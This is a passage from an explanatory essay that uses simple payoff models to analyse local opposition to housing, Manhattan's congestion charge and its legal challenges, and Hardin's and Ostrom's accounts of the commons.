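| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 |

Refusing leaves a district 2 better off however many others build, so it is the dominant strategy. But if all ten refuse, each gets 0, whereas if all ten build, each gains 7, a benefit of 10 minus a burden of 3.

This is the same many-player dilemma as the neighbours' common fund. A district that hosts a block gives up 3 and gets back 1, while the city as a whole gets 10. If nine districts build and one refuses, the free rider gets 9 and each builder makes a net gain of 6. Builders make a net gain once at least four districts build.

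The result depends on how large the deciding unit is. If the ten districts merged into two boroughs of five, a borough would gain 5 and lose 3 from each block it built, so it would build out of self-interest. The benefits of a block may also reach beyond the city. If a block were worth only 0.2 to each of the ten districts, and the rest of the gain went to commuters and newcomers, the city would rightly conclude that a block in every district would leave it worse off, although the region might gain a great deal.

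### Why councils refuse

In many American cities, councillors follow the wishes of the member whose district is affected. This custom, known as aldermanic privilege, gives each district a veto. *City Unplanning*, by the legal scholar David Schleicher (2013), uses it to explain why city councils don't escape this dilemma. If all ten councillors instead voted on each block according to their own district's interest, every block would pass by nine votes to one, and every district would end up with 7.

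The custom protects councillors from each other. Nine of them could vote to put all ten blocks in the tenth district, which would then gain 10 and lose 30, while each of the others gained 10 and lost nothing. A councillor who fears this may prefer a veto and no new homes to majority rule. *Planning an Affordable City* (Hills and Schleicher, 2015) compares this with public spending, where legislators approve one another's local projects as insurance against being left out, and together spend more than any of them wants.

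Schleicher says that councillors often face a prisoner's dilemma. They would rather see new homes built throughout the city than nowhere, but each prefers restrictions in their own district whatever happens elsewhere. In a national legislature, party leaders can hold members to a bargain. Most American cities have non-partisan elections or a single dominant party, so nobody there has that power.

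Repetition can sustain cooperation between two players, but it doesn't help the ten districts when projects come up one at a time. The district whose turn comes last has no reason to accept its block, so cooperation unravels from the end, as in any game with a known last round. If the districts instead all decided together every year, and stopped building for ever once anyone refused, a 2 in 9 chance of another round would be enough to keep them all building. Schleicher adds that there are too few rounds for retaliation to work. New York changed its zoning (the rules on what owners may build on each piece of land) a little over a hundred times between 2002 and 2009, less than once per council district in each four-year term. A councillor who accepts a building and is then let down by the others is also left with that building permanently.

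Large developers use their money and influence for their own projects. Schleicher argues that they have little reason to fight a downzoning, a change that reduces what owners may build in an area, because it usually comes before any developer has a plan there. It hurts owners who might have added a flat or put up a small building, for whom getting an exemption can cost more than the profit. Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, this second mechanism would restrict building even if councillors trusted each other.

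There is less direct evidence for the theory than for the shortage it is meant to explain. Studies have found that councils elected by district oppose unwanted facilities such as group homes more often than councils elected by the whole city. Schleicher concedes that he would like more evidence.

### Homeowners who do not want cheaper homes

In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the American economist William Fischel notes that a home is most owners' largest asset by far, and that they cannot spread the risk as they could by buying shares in many companies. His *Rise of Homevoters* (2016) adds that they can insure against fire and theft but not against a change in the neighbourhood. These owners, whom Fischel calls homevoters, therefore watch the local council closely, vote in its elections and resist denser building.

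Stanford Graduate School of Business (2022) summarises a turnout study that supports him. Buying a home made people more likely to vote in local elections, and the effect was more than twice as large for the most expensive tenth of homes as for the cheapest tenth. In Ohio, the effect nearly doubled when a zoning measure was on the ballot. The data do not show which way the new owners voted.

Fischel's homeowners face a different game from Schleicher's councillors, because the homeowners lose when house prices fall. If each block were worth −1 to a district instead of 1, ten blocks would leave every district 13 worse off, and the districts would get exactly what they want by refusing them all. The losers would be renters and people who would like to move to the city, many of whom have no vote there. A bargain between the districts could not help, because they would gain nothing from it. The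 legal scholar Robert Ellickson compared towns like this to monopolists, since they raise the price of what they already own by limiting the supply.

Fischel had small towns and suburbs in mind, where homeowners are the majority and know what the council is doing. In a large city with many renters, his account and Schleicher's may each describe some of the voters.

### Renters who want homes somewhere else

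Telling the two accounts apart requires asking the same people about building across the city and building near home. Michael Hankinson asked about both in two surveys for *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?* (2018), and Hankinson's 2017 working paper reports the figures in detail.

The first was a national survey of 3,019 Americans. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary buildings and chose one from each pair. The buildings differed at random in seven features, including height, the share of affordable flats and the distance from the respondent's home, so Hankinson could measure the effect of distance separately from the others. Respondents also said whether they would support building 10 per cent more homes in their own city.

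The 10 per cent increase in their city's homes was supported by 28 per cent of homeowners and 59 per cent of renters. Moving a building from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away reduced homeowners' support by 8 percentage points if it had no affordable flats and by 12 points if it had some. Renters on average did not mind having a building close by, and they liked buildings with affordable flats better the closer they were. But in the most expensive fifth of cities, renters' support for a building without affordable flats fell by 12 points when it was close to home, although their support for more homes across the city was as high as in other cities.

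The second survey covered 1,660 voters leaving polling stations in San Francisco in November 2015. They had just voted on Proposition I, which would have stopped most building in the Mission District for at least 18 months, except for small projects and homes reserved for people on low and middle incomes.

| | Homeowners | Renters |
|---|---|---|
| Would vote for 10 per cent more homes in the city | 73% | 84% |
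| Would vote for a similar ban in their own neighbourhood | 40% | 62% |
| Would vote for the ban, among those who want more homes in the city | 37% | 52% |

The last row comes closest to showing the dilemma in individual voters. More than half of the renters who wanted the city to build would have kept most market-rate building out of their own neighbourhood. Hankinson argues that one new block hardly changes rents across a city, but landlords may take it as a sign that a cheap neighbourhood has become fashionable. A renter there risks immediate eviction or a higher rent in return for a small saving years later. Her cost of 3 may include losing her home, and few people would think it selfish to avoid that.

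The national figures fit Fischel's account better. Most homeowners outside San Francisco did not want more building even across their city, so refusing it nearby did not mean giving up something they wanted. The San Francisco answers can also be read another way, because the ban exempted affordable housing and the question about 10 per cent more homes did not say what kind. A renter could consistently support both the ban and the increase if they wanted more cheap flats, including nearby, but no expensive ones anywhere.

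### Packages and payments

If the ten districts vote on all ten blocks together, each compares 7 with 0 and votes yes. Hills and Schleicher propose that cities do this through plans that cover the whole city or many neighbourhoods, settle them all at once, and are difficult to change afterwards one site at a time. The mayor, who answers to voters across the city, would draw up the plan, and the council could only accept or reject it. If councillors could amend it, each would ask to remove the block in her own district, and colleagues used to deferring to her would agree.

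Two cities have done something similar. Philadelphia set up a commission to rewrite a zoning code that had changed little since 1962, and the council had to vote for or against its proposals as a whole. The council accepted them in 2011, allowing taller buildings downtown and more construction without special permission, but the new map that was supposed to follow had stalled when Hills and Schleicher wrote. In Dallas in 2006, a special commission drew up a plan, and the council chose a denser alternative proposed by the city's staff. These cases show that councils will accept a package, but not how many more homes result.

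Schleicher takes other remedies from trade policy. American tariffs stayed high for decades because each protected industry fought hard for its own, while consumers each lost too little to object. In 1934 Congress let the president trade tariff cuts for cuts by other countries, which gave exporters a reason to lobby against tariffs at home. A "zoning budget" would work similarly. Each year the city would set a target for new homes and forbid downzoning until it had met the target. After that, it would have to offset each downzoning by allowing more homes elsewhere. Developers would have to lobby for a high target before they knew which sites would benefit, and small builders would gain from their efforts.

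A payment can make even a single block acceptable to the district that hosts it. If each of the other nine districts gave the host 0.25, the host would receive 2.25 and gain 0.25 overall, and the others would each keep 0.75. This would turn a gain in the total into a Pareto improvement, like the coins for the driver who moves the mattress. Schleicher's version would use the extra tax from a new building to give residents a temporary property tax cut whenever their community board approved a project.

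### When a higher authority decides

Auckland combined a region-wide package with an override by national government. New Zealand's parliament merged the region's eight councils into one in 2010. A panel chosen by national ministers then heard objections to a single regional plan, and the new council adopted most of the panel's recommendations in 2016. The plan allowed denser building on about three-quarters of residential land.

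The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared building permits on this land with permits on land where the rules had stayed the same. They estimated that the reform led to about 21,800 extra homes in five years, or 4 per cent of the region's housing. In a separate study, Greenaway-McGrevy used a weighted average of other New Zealand towns to estimate what rents would have been without the reform. After six years, the rent for a three-bedroom home was 26 to 33 per cent below this estimate.

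The evidence on building is stronger than the evidence on rents. Critics such as the economist Cameron Murray argue that construction was already growing quickly and might have kept growing quickly anyway, in which case fewer of the new homes were extra. The rent figure comes from one city and depends on how well the other towns serve as a comparison. New Zealand closed its borders during the pandemic, which probably reduced demand in Auckland more than elsewhere.

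American states have overridden their cities more narrowly. From 2016 California required cities to let owners add a small second home to their plot, and permits for these homes rose from roughly a thousand that year to more than 20,000 in 2022. A later Californian law let owners split a plot and build up to four homes on it, but researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, counted only a few hundred applications in 13 cities in its first full year. Removing a local veto does not lead to new homes if the remaining fees and conditions make them unprofitable. These counts have no comparison group, so they don't show exactly how many homes the laws produced.

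Hills and Schleicher warn that moving decisions up to a region or a state may recreate the dilemma there. State legislators represent districts too, and they could adopt the same custom of deferring to each other.

### Do opponents expect rents to fall?

According to *The Folk Economics of Housing* (Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija, 2025), most voters do not believe that new homes lower rents, although the argument so far has assumed that they know this. In three surveys of people in American cities and suburbs, only a minority expected a large increase in their region's housing to reduce prices or rents. An earlier version, *Folk Economics and the Persistence of Political Opposition to New Housing* (Nall, Elmendorf and Oklobdzija, 2024), puts that minority at 30 to 40 per cent. A similar share expected prices to rise, and about 30 per cent expected no effect. Most renters and many homeowners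 said they wanted lower prices.

The respondents understood supply and demand better in other markets. Elmendorf told the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that virtually everybody expected a shortage of new cars to raise the price of used ones. On housing, the respondents blamed landlords and developers.

In the ten-district city, these beliefs change the game without changing what anyone does at home.

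| What voters think each block does to rents | Their own block alone | All ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers them (worth 1) | −2 | 7 |
| Has no effect (worth 0) | −3 | −3 |
| Raises them (worth −1) | −4 | −13 |

Voters in every row refuse a block in their own district, but only those in the first row face a social dilemma. The others are not free riding, since they do not think other districts' blocks benefit them. If rents do fall, these voters are closer to the walker in fog than to the bareheaded skater, because they could do better with information they lack. It would be wrong to call them either selfish or shrewd. A citywide bargain would not tempt them either, because they would see an offer worth 7 as a loss of 3 or 13.

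The surveys do not show that these beliefs cause the opposition. Nall and colleagues did not try to change people's beliefs about rents, so they could not test whether support for building would change too. They also found that the same people gave very different answers at different times, which suggests that most had hardly thought about the question. Such weak beliefs seem unlikely to bring people to a public meeting on a weekday evening. Worries about traffic or, as the Ohio turnout figures suggest, house values could be a stronger motive.

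Other experiments show that both self-interest and ideas about fairness matter. Nall and colleagues describe one in which support for new housing dropped by twenty percentage points when the question emphasised developers' profits. They also cite *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology* (2021), by William Marble and Clayton Nall, in which liberal homeowners were less willing to support flats nearby when told only that these would lower prices, and more willing when reminded that they would help families on low and middle incomes. People who did not believe that new flats lower prices would have had less reason to react to the message about prices.

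Voters' mistaken beliefs about housing weaken the case for state control more than they weaken the case that local opposition is a coordination failure. Supporters of state control hope that voters who think about the whole region will choose to build. Elmendorf and colleagues found that large majorities in both parties supported price controls, subsidies for buyers and renters, and restrictions on supposed culprits, and expected these to work better than allowing more homes. A state that followed its voters might therefore cap rents instead. According to a podcast from the Niskanen Center, an American policy institute, reformers have nevertheless won new state laws and a federal one without persuading the public.

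### The case for local control

A distant government can underestimate neighbours' losses. If a block would cause its host district a loss of 12 because it would destroy a well-loved park, the city would lose by building it, and the people who use the park are most likely to know that. Many American cities gave neighbourhoods a say after the slum clearances and urban motorways of the mid-twentieth century. Hankinson, who favours more decisions at city level, warns that voters would see a return to central power as a step backwards. Electing councillors across the whole city could end aldermanic privilege, but it also weakens the representation of minorities.

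Fischel goes further. His central claim, quoted in *Homes Rule*, a review of his book (Fennell, 2002), is that homeowners' concern for house values leads them to more efficient decisions than a higher level of government would make. They support good schools and keep out polluters because both affect the price of their homes. According to The Urbanist, a Seattle news site, he also points out that they sometimes accept a landfill if the compensation is high enough.

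He and the economist Robert Nelson saw zoning as a property right that a town holds collectively and can sell. A developer who gained more than 2 from a block could pay the host district to accept it, and the block would be built without a plan or override. But American law limits what towns can charge for permission to build. A developer can also offer only part of what the new flats earn, and cannot collect from tenants elsewhere whose rents fall.

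The theory also relies on competition between towns, since people who dislike one town's rules can move to another. That competition is weaker when a city has jobs that exist nowhere else. Biber, Gualco-Nelson and Marantz (2022) conclude that the theory no longer describes how dividing a region among many small governments affects its economy.

Some reformers want to make the decision even more local. Myers (2019) discusses Ellickson's proposal to let the residents of one stretch of street vote to allow denser building on their own land. If the permission added 5 to the value of that land, the residents would gain that 5 plus 1 from lower rents and lose 3 from the disruption, so they would vote yes even if no other street did. England already lets a parish approve some building on its own green belt, the protected land around towns. When Myers wrote, nobody had tried Ellickson's proposal.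 It would work best where land is expensive enough for the gain to cover the neighbours' losses, and would do little for renters on the street, who would live with the disruption but own none of the land.

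## Charging drivers to enter Manhattan

A district that loses 3 by hosting a housing block may still accept it if the other districts compensate it. A road charge instead makes a driver pay for the delay she causes other people, and she can then judge whether the trip is still worth making. The charge changes her payoffs without changing her motives. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

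In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose players are fined 2.5 for defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −1.5, less than the 0 from cooperating. Any fine above 2 makes cooperating the dominant strategy, so both players cooperate and neither pays the fine.

A road is different because some people ought to use it. They will pay the charge even when the scheme works as intended, so the size of the charge and how the money is used both matter.

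### How large the toll should be

Suppose a trip on a road takes t(x) minutes when x cars use it, so its drivers spend x × t(x) minutes in total. One more car adds t(x) + x × t′(x) minutes to that total, where t′(x) is the time the extra car adds to each trip. The new driver spends t(x) minutes on her own trip, and the other drivers together lose x × t′(x) minutes. A toll equal to the value of that lost time makes her take it into account.

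At the best split, each driver on Pigou's narrow road delays the others by a total of 30 minutes, so the toll should be worth 30 minutes. The toll plus the 30-minute drive then matches the 60 minutes on the wide road, and selfish drivers divide evenly between the two roads without anyone directing them.

But no driver is better off than before. Each of the 1,000 used to spend 60 minutes on the trip, and each now spends either 60 minutes or 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30. The whole gain is the toll revenue. The table gives tolls and revenue in minutes, with the revenue spread over all 1,000 drivers.

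| Toll | Share on the narrow road | Trip on the narrow road | Average travel time | Revenue per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60 min | 60 min | 0 |
| 15 min | 75% | 45 min | 48.8 min | 11.3 min |
| 30 min | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 15 min |
| 45 min | 25% | 15 min | 48.8 min | 11.3 min |
| 60 min | 0% | – | 60 min | 0 |

In every row the revenue equals the travel time saved. Time spent in a queue benefits nobody, but somebody receives the toll. A toll of 45 minutes is as bad as one of 15, because the higher toll keeps people off a road that could carry them with little delay to anyone else.

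If the region shares the revenue equally among all 1,000 drivers, each gets back 15 minutes' worth and ends up as well off as with a 45-minute trip, which is a Pareto improvement. The refund must not depend on the route, because returning each toll to the driver who paid it would make the narrow road free in effect, and it would fill up again. If the region spends the money on buses, the passengers gain and the drivers are no better or worse off than before the toll, but if it wastes the money, nobody gains.

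The toll affects drivers differently depending on how much they value their time. Suppose the toll is $15, and half the drivers value an hour at $40 and the other half at $20. Saving half an hour is worth $20 to the first group, who pay the toll, and $10 to the second, who take the wide road. Each driver in the first group used to spend an hour, worth $40, and now spends half an hour and $15, worth $35 in total. Drivers in the second group still spend an hour. The toll therefore leaves some drivers better off and none worse off, even before the region spends the $7,500 it has collected.

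This depends on the wide road being no worse than the jammed narrow one. If the only alternative were a bus that took 75 minutes, a driver in the second group would be $5 worse off whether he paid the toll or took the bus. The toll revenue could easily compensate him, but someone would have to decide to spend it that way.

### Seventy years of proposals

The economist William Vickrey first proposed charging drivers in Manhattan in the 1950s. According to *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), Congress blocked a later plan in 1977, another came to nothing in 1987, and a third failed in the state Assembly in 2008. New York State authorised the present scheme in 2019. Governor Kathy Hochul paused it indefinitely in June 2024, a few weeks before it was due to start. She revived it that November at $9 a day, although the board of the Metropolitan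 Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the city's public transport, had approved $15.

The charge took effect on 5 January 2025. It covers Manhattan south of 60th Street, except for the FDR Drive and the West Side Highway, two expressways along the rivers. The charge for a car is $9, once a day, to enter between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and $2.25 at other times. It is higher for lorries and buses and lower for motorcycles. For taxis it is 75 cents a trip, and for ride-hailing cars $1.50.

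In theory the toll should equal the cost of the delay a driver causes, which varies by street and by minute. But a driver who enters Manhattan at 5:30 in the morning pays the same as one who enters in the afternoon, historically the most congested time, and a driver who parks all day pays the same as one who drives around for ten hours. Cook and colleagues describe existing schemes as far from the theoretical ideal because their tolls don't match the delay each driver causes and because they charge for only a few of a region's roads.

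Charging for only some roads could push traffic onto the rest. Cook and colleagues cite a survey of economists, taken before the launch, in which 90 per cent agreed that the toll would substantially reduce congestion in the zone, but most were uncertain about its effect on the roads just outside.

### Faster traffic inside and outside the zone

Cook and colleagues used anonymised Google Maps records to measure speeds on individual stretches of road and on trips between particular places. They estimated what speeds would have been without the toll using generalised synthetic control. This method identifies trends shared by other large American cities, uses the months before the toll began to estimate how closely New York followed each trend, and projects New York's speeds forward. The estimated effect of the toll is the difference between the actual and projected speeds.

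Average speeds in the zone rose by 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and about 10 per cent after that. It was largest in the afternoon and continued into the evening after the $9 period ended. Extreme delays also became less common, which helps people who have to leave early in case the traffic is bad.

To study roads outside the zone, the researchers calculated what share of the drivers on each stretch also drove in the zone during the same trip. If the toll removed a tenth of the trips into the zone, a road where that share was half would lose a twentieth of its traffic. They used trips from before the launch so that route changes caused by the toll would not distort the measure. On roads where the share was at least 80 per cent, such as the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4 per cent. On highways and main roads where the share was below 20 per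 cent, speeds rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent. They found little sign of slowdowns on any road that would offset these gains.

The next table shows the effect on whole trips by car.

| Trip | Rise in average speed | Pays to enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Into the zone | 3.7% | Yes |
| Within the zone | 4% | No |
| Out of the zone | 6.2% | No |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% | No |

Removing a few cars from a crowded road can save a lot of time. In the earlier example, the road that took 35 minutes before it was widened would take 30 with 10 per cent fewer vehicles, and speeds would be 17 per cent higher. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reports that, by the MTA's count, traffic in Manhattan has fallen 15 per cent since the toll began.

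### Why the traffic has not come back

When a city widens a road, the new drivers it attracts can cancel the whole gain in speed. The toll also makes driving quicker, but anyone tempted by the quicker trip has to pay $9. Suppose a great many people would drive into Manhattan for free if the trip took 35 minutes or less, and that they value 10 minutes at $9. With the toll, they will drive only if the trip takes 25 minutes or less, so traffic will build until it takes 25 minutes and then stop growing.

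Cook and colleagues think the figure fell from 15 to 10 per cent because some drivers came back once they learned how much faster the roads were. They expect speeds to stay above their level before the charge, since drivers still have to pay the $9.

The toll's gains are less likely to last on roads outside the zone. Drivers who use the Lincoln Tunnel approaches without entering Manhattan don't pay the toll, so it frees up space for them much as a wider road would, and new drivers could gradually fill that space. Induced traffic can take years to build up, and the Manhattan toll has been running for less than two years.

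### Who gains

Drivers in Pigou's example gain nothing from the toll until someone spends the revenue, but many drivers in New York gain without paying it. Each car trip the toll prevents leaves more room on every road the driver would have used, including those without a toll.

If a commuter's drive to work in the zone took an hour each way, the average gains for trips in and out would save her 2.1 minutes in the morning and 3.5 in the evening. Counting only those 5.6 minutes, the $9 toll is worth it to her only if she values an hour at more than about $96. If two people share the car, each needs to value an hour at only about $48. She also benefits from more predictable trips, and from better trains if she ever uses them. But most people who pay the toll every day are probably worse off, not counting the benefits of what the toll revenue pays for.

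A driver whose hour-long trip stays outside the zone saves between 14 and 67 seconds and pays no toll. These trips far outnumber tolled ones. If there were fifty for every tolled trip, and each were half a minute shorter, they would save 25 minutes in total, compared with about two minutes on the tolled trip. Cook and colleagues conclude that untolled trips account for most of the gain to drivers as a whole. This conclusion depends on counting very small savings in full, and drivers may not notice half a minute.

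The revenue goes to public transport. The toll raised $500 million in 2025 (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*), and the MTA uses the income to back billions of dollars in bonds for large projects. In October 2026 Hochul presented new lifts at the 42nd Street–Bryant Park station as one of the toll's benefits (Meyer and Colon, 2026, *MTA Lawyer To Judge*). Lifts most help people who cannot use stairs, many of whom have never paid the toll.

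Drivers can also gain when other people take the train. In the earlier example, where trains improve as more people use them, the 10,000 commuters all ended up with 30-minute trips, by road or rail. If the city charges drivers a toll worth 4 minutes, the number of drivers falls from 2,500 to 1,500. The road then takes 22 minutes, or 26 counting the toll, and the more frequent trains also take 26. Everyone is 4 minutes better off, including the people who pay the toll, even before the city spends the revenue. New York is the American city where this is most likely to happen, because so many people there already travel by train. But nobody has shown that it has happened, and it would require the MTA to run more trains for the extra passengers.

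### Ambulances, air and shops

Ambulances do not choose their trips based on the toll, so they benefit from emptier streets without adding to the traffic. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.6 million emergency calls and compared those just south of 60th Street with those just north of it, before and after the toll began in January 2025. Most differences between the two areas existed before the toll, so a new gap at the boundary is probably due to it. Near the boundary, passenger car traffic fell by about 21 per cent and total ambulance travel time by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent.

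The comparison also avoids confusing the toll's effect with that of a new ambulance policy. At around the same time, the fire department, which runs the city's ambulance service, told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital. That could shorten trips on both sides of 60th Street, so a study that compared the zone with the whole of the rest of the city might attribute some of those savings to the toll. If the toll also sped up traffic just north of the boundary, as Cook and colleagues' results suggest, the estimate is too low. Drivers who park or detour just outside the zone would push the estimate up, but Chikish and colleagues found little evidence of traffic moving to neighbouring areas.

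The evidence on air quality is less favourable than the scheme's supporters often suggest. Cook and colleagues used a network of private air sensors and found no detectable change in fine particles in the zone. MTA chair Janno Lieber said in November 2026 that there were documented improvements. Charles Komanoff, whose August 2026 column "Congestion Pricing Was Never About Air Quality" is listed on Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing* page, thinks a new report from the city's health department should end worries about the toll's effect on the region's air. Fine particles drift in from outside the city and come from heating and cooking, so a modest fall in traffic in one part of Manhattan may not change them much.

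Cook and colleagues also looked for the harm to business that opponents had predicted. They found no detectable change in foot traffic or in card spending at shops and restaurants in the zone. Since fewer people came by car, this suggests that others came by other means, or that drivers had never been a large share of customers.

### Is it fair?

In a 2026 statement from her office, Nicole Malliotakis, who represents Staten Island and part of Brooklyn in Congress, calls the toll an "unfair and burdensome congestion tax" on commuters. The calculation for the hour-long commute supports her in part, because a regular driver pays far more than the time saved is likely to be worth to them. But before the toll, that driver delayed other people without paying for it. Whether the toll is an unfair burden or the end of an unearned benefit depends on whether drivers had a right to use the road free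 of charge, which measurements of speed cannot settle.

The same $9 also means more to a cleaner than to a lawyer. Cook and colleagues found that the speed gains were broadly shared across richer and poorer neighbourhoods and reached many outlying areas. Wealthy places were therefore not the only ones to get faster roads, but this does not show who pays the charge. A poor commuter who drives because no train runs near her home would lose more than her neighbours gain from a slightly faster trip to the supermarket. The scheme could compensate people like her by charging them less or giving them part of the revenue, though this would leave a little less money for the trains.

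Some of the people who pay the toll, such as drivers from New Jersey, cannot vote for the New York legislature that authorised it, much as people who want to move to an expensive suburb cannot vote for its council. New York has an incentive to charge outsiders and spend the money on its own residents, although the toll also speeds up many New Jersey drivers' trips.

New York voters viewed the charge more favourably after its launch, according to two 2025 studies, one by Dreyfuss and one by Yang, cited by Cook and colleagues. Dreyfuss attributes the change to people's difficulty in predicting how others would respond. Before the launch, a driver could easily picture paying $9 but not the drivers who would stay away because of it. The Japanese students made a similar mistake in the other direction when they welcomed the extra link in Braess's network, which they later wanted removed. Lieber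 says that even drivers have changed their minds in polls, though he runs the agency that receives the money. People may also simply have got used to paying.

### The fight in the courts

In February 2025, six weeks after the launch, President Trump's transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, withdrew the Biden administration's approval of the toll and told New York to end it. The state kept charging and the MTA sued. On 3 March 2026 Lewis Liman, a federal judge appointed by Trump (Washington Examiner, *Judge rules NYC congestion pricing legal in battle with federal government*, 2026), ruled for the MTA. He held that the federal agencies had no authority to take back the approval and called Duffy's actions "arbitrary and capricious" (quoted in Mass Transit, *Judge rejects Trump Administration's attempt to eliminate congestion pricing in NYC*). He noted that the legislature had passed the toll,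 the governor had signed it and the federal government had approved it. "The democratic process worked," he wrote, though according to CBS News he left room for opponents to try again.

The federal government appealed in June. It argues that the approval was a contract, so the case belonged in a specialised court that hears financial claims against the government. It also argues that, even if the approval was not a contract, an agency can reconsider it when its priorities change (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). New York's agencies replied that the government cannot back out of such agreements without justification, according to Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*. The ruling matters a good deal because the MTA has borrowed against years of future tolls.

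Opponents outside the city have lost too. On 13 July 2026 the same appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected a case brought by two suburban counties, Rockland and Orange. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that they had argued the toll was discriminatory and restricted motorists' constitutional right to travel. The decision binds lower courts in the circuit that hear similar arguments. Colon (2026), *MTA Attorneys Accuse Feds Of Ethical Breach In Congestion Pricing Lawsuit*, reports that one such case, brought by the Long Island town of Hempstead, was still open in late October. Hempstead is suing the federal highway agency for approving the toll, so the Trump administration has to answer for a scheme it wants to end, and its lawyers offered little defence.

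Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026), posted on 24 November 2026, appeared to announce another ruling but is almost certainly about Liman's March decision. It credits the story to the *Wall Street Journal* and quotes Hochul as saying that congestion pricing "is legal, it works, and it is here to stay", the same words Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported her saying after the March decision. Meyer and Colon, writing six days after the Political Wire post, mention no new ruling and describe the appeal as still pending.

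On 18 November the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) offered $100 million in new grants to help cities of more than a million people reduce congestion. Nessen quotes the original announcement, which listed "HOV toll lanes, as well as congestion, cordon, and parking pricing programs" among the projects it would fund. HOV lanes are for cars with several people in them, and cordon pricing is the kind of charge that Manhattan has. The agency soon edited the text. *Trump’s Transportation Department to Invest $100 Million to Tackle Congestion* now lists only "HOV lanes as well as parking pricing programs", with no mention of tolls, congestion pricing or cordon pricing.

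Lieber called the original announcement "a pretty remarkable about-face", but it is weaker evidence of a change in position than he suggested. The law requires the department to let cities apply for money for congestion charges, as Meyer and Colon explain, but not to give them any. The MTA's lawyers nevertheless wrote to the appeals court on 20 November, asking what had changed about the administration's priorities if it was offering to pay for the same policy elsewhere. By the end of the month the court had not ruled, and drivers entering the zone were still paying $9.

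## Whether the analysis replaces moral judgement

A commuter who switches to the train to save the $9 Manhattan charge frees the same amount of road space whether she is public-spirited or cares about nobody else. If a well-chosen rule works regardless of motive, it may seem pointless to call anyone selfish. The ecologist Garrett Hardin came close to that conclusion in "The Tragedy of the Commons", the essay that made the overgrazed pasture famous.

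### Hardin's distrust of conscience

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, held that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system when it is performed. His example is a plainsman who kills a bison, cuts out the tongue for his dinner and leaves the rest. When the herds were enormous, nobody would miss what he wasted, but with only a few thousand bison left the same act would be appalling. Braess's link is a clearer example. A planner would want every commuter to use it when the region has 2,000 commuters, but only 500 to use it when the region has 4,000.

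Hardin gave two reasons for distrusting appeals to conscience. The first concerns population growth, his main subject. He argued that if a government merely asks couples to have fewer children, those who agree will have fewer descendants than those who refuse, so conscience will become rarer, whether children inherit it or learn it at home. The second reason, which also applies to roads and pastures, is that a person who hears such an appeal knows that others will condemn him if he refuses, and suspects that they will privately think him a simpleton if he agrees.

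Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". A bank robber treats the bank as if it were a commons, and nobody tries to stop him by appealing to his sense of responsibility. Parking meters are a milder kind of coercion, because a city can discourage shoppers from parking all day by making it expensive, without forbidding it. Hardin admitted that such arrangements could be unjust, but he thought injustice was better than ruin.

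The analysis leaves more room for moral judgement than it seems to. Even if the wrongness of adding a cow depends on how full the pasture is, adding one to a full pasture is still wrong, and a herdsman who knows it is full has no excuse. People also have to agree to bind one another before any coercion can start. City councillors who each defend a veto over new housing already have the power to do this, but they don't use it.

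Hardin was too quick to conclude that only coercion could limit population growth, his main example. World fertility has fallen from about five children per woman when he wrote to little more than two, mostly in countries that never forced anyone to have a smaller family. The decline may not be due to conscience, since richer and better educated couples often want fewer children for their own sake.

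### Commons that people look after

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a shared resource had made their own rules and kept to them, some for centuries. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes about a hundred fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, who used to fight over the best places to set their nets. They agreed on a list of named sites, far enough apart that one net does not block the fish from the next. Each September they draw lots for a starting site. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day after that, so everybody gets a turn at the good places.

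Cheating is hard because the man whose turn it is at a good site will be there at dawn to defend it, and the others will support him because they want their own turns respected. The arrangement resembles the rota that would send each of Pigou's drivers along the slow road every other day. But unlike a driver who breaks the rota, an intruder at a fishing site takes it from one particular person, who sees him do it.

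In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 let no one send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. An official could fine offenders and keep half the money. Ostrom found that in lasting arrangements, penalties usually started small and grew with repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone cutting grass out of season could demand sake from him. Even when the penalty is small, the offender learns that people have noticed, and everyone else learns that they are not the only ones keeping the rule. This answers Hardin's worry that a person who holds back while others take more is a simpleton.

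Ostrom won a share of the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. The Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons* distinguishes a resource open to everyone, which overuse may destroy, from one to which a community controls access. Hardin later accepted the point and said he should have written of an "unmanaged" commons. He had set enforcement and conscience against each other, but members of the communities Ostrom studied enforced the rules and also thought it shameful to break them. These were mostly small groups of people who expected to go on living beside each other. Strangers on a motorway lack the records and reputations that such a system needs.

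### Moral motives that help, and some that don't

The British philosopher Derek Parfit compared political and psychological solutions to the prisoner's dilemma in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A political solution changes the situation, for instance with a fine. A psychological one changes what people want to do: they may become trustworthy and exchange promises, become reluctant to free-ride, or care more about each other. Parfit pointed out that moral motives can work where nobody can enforce a rule, and can save the cost of enforcement where somebody can.

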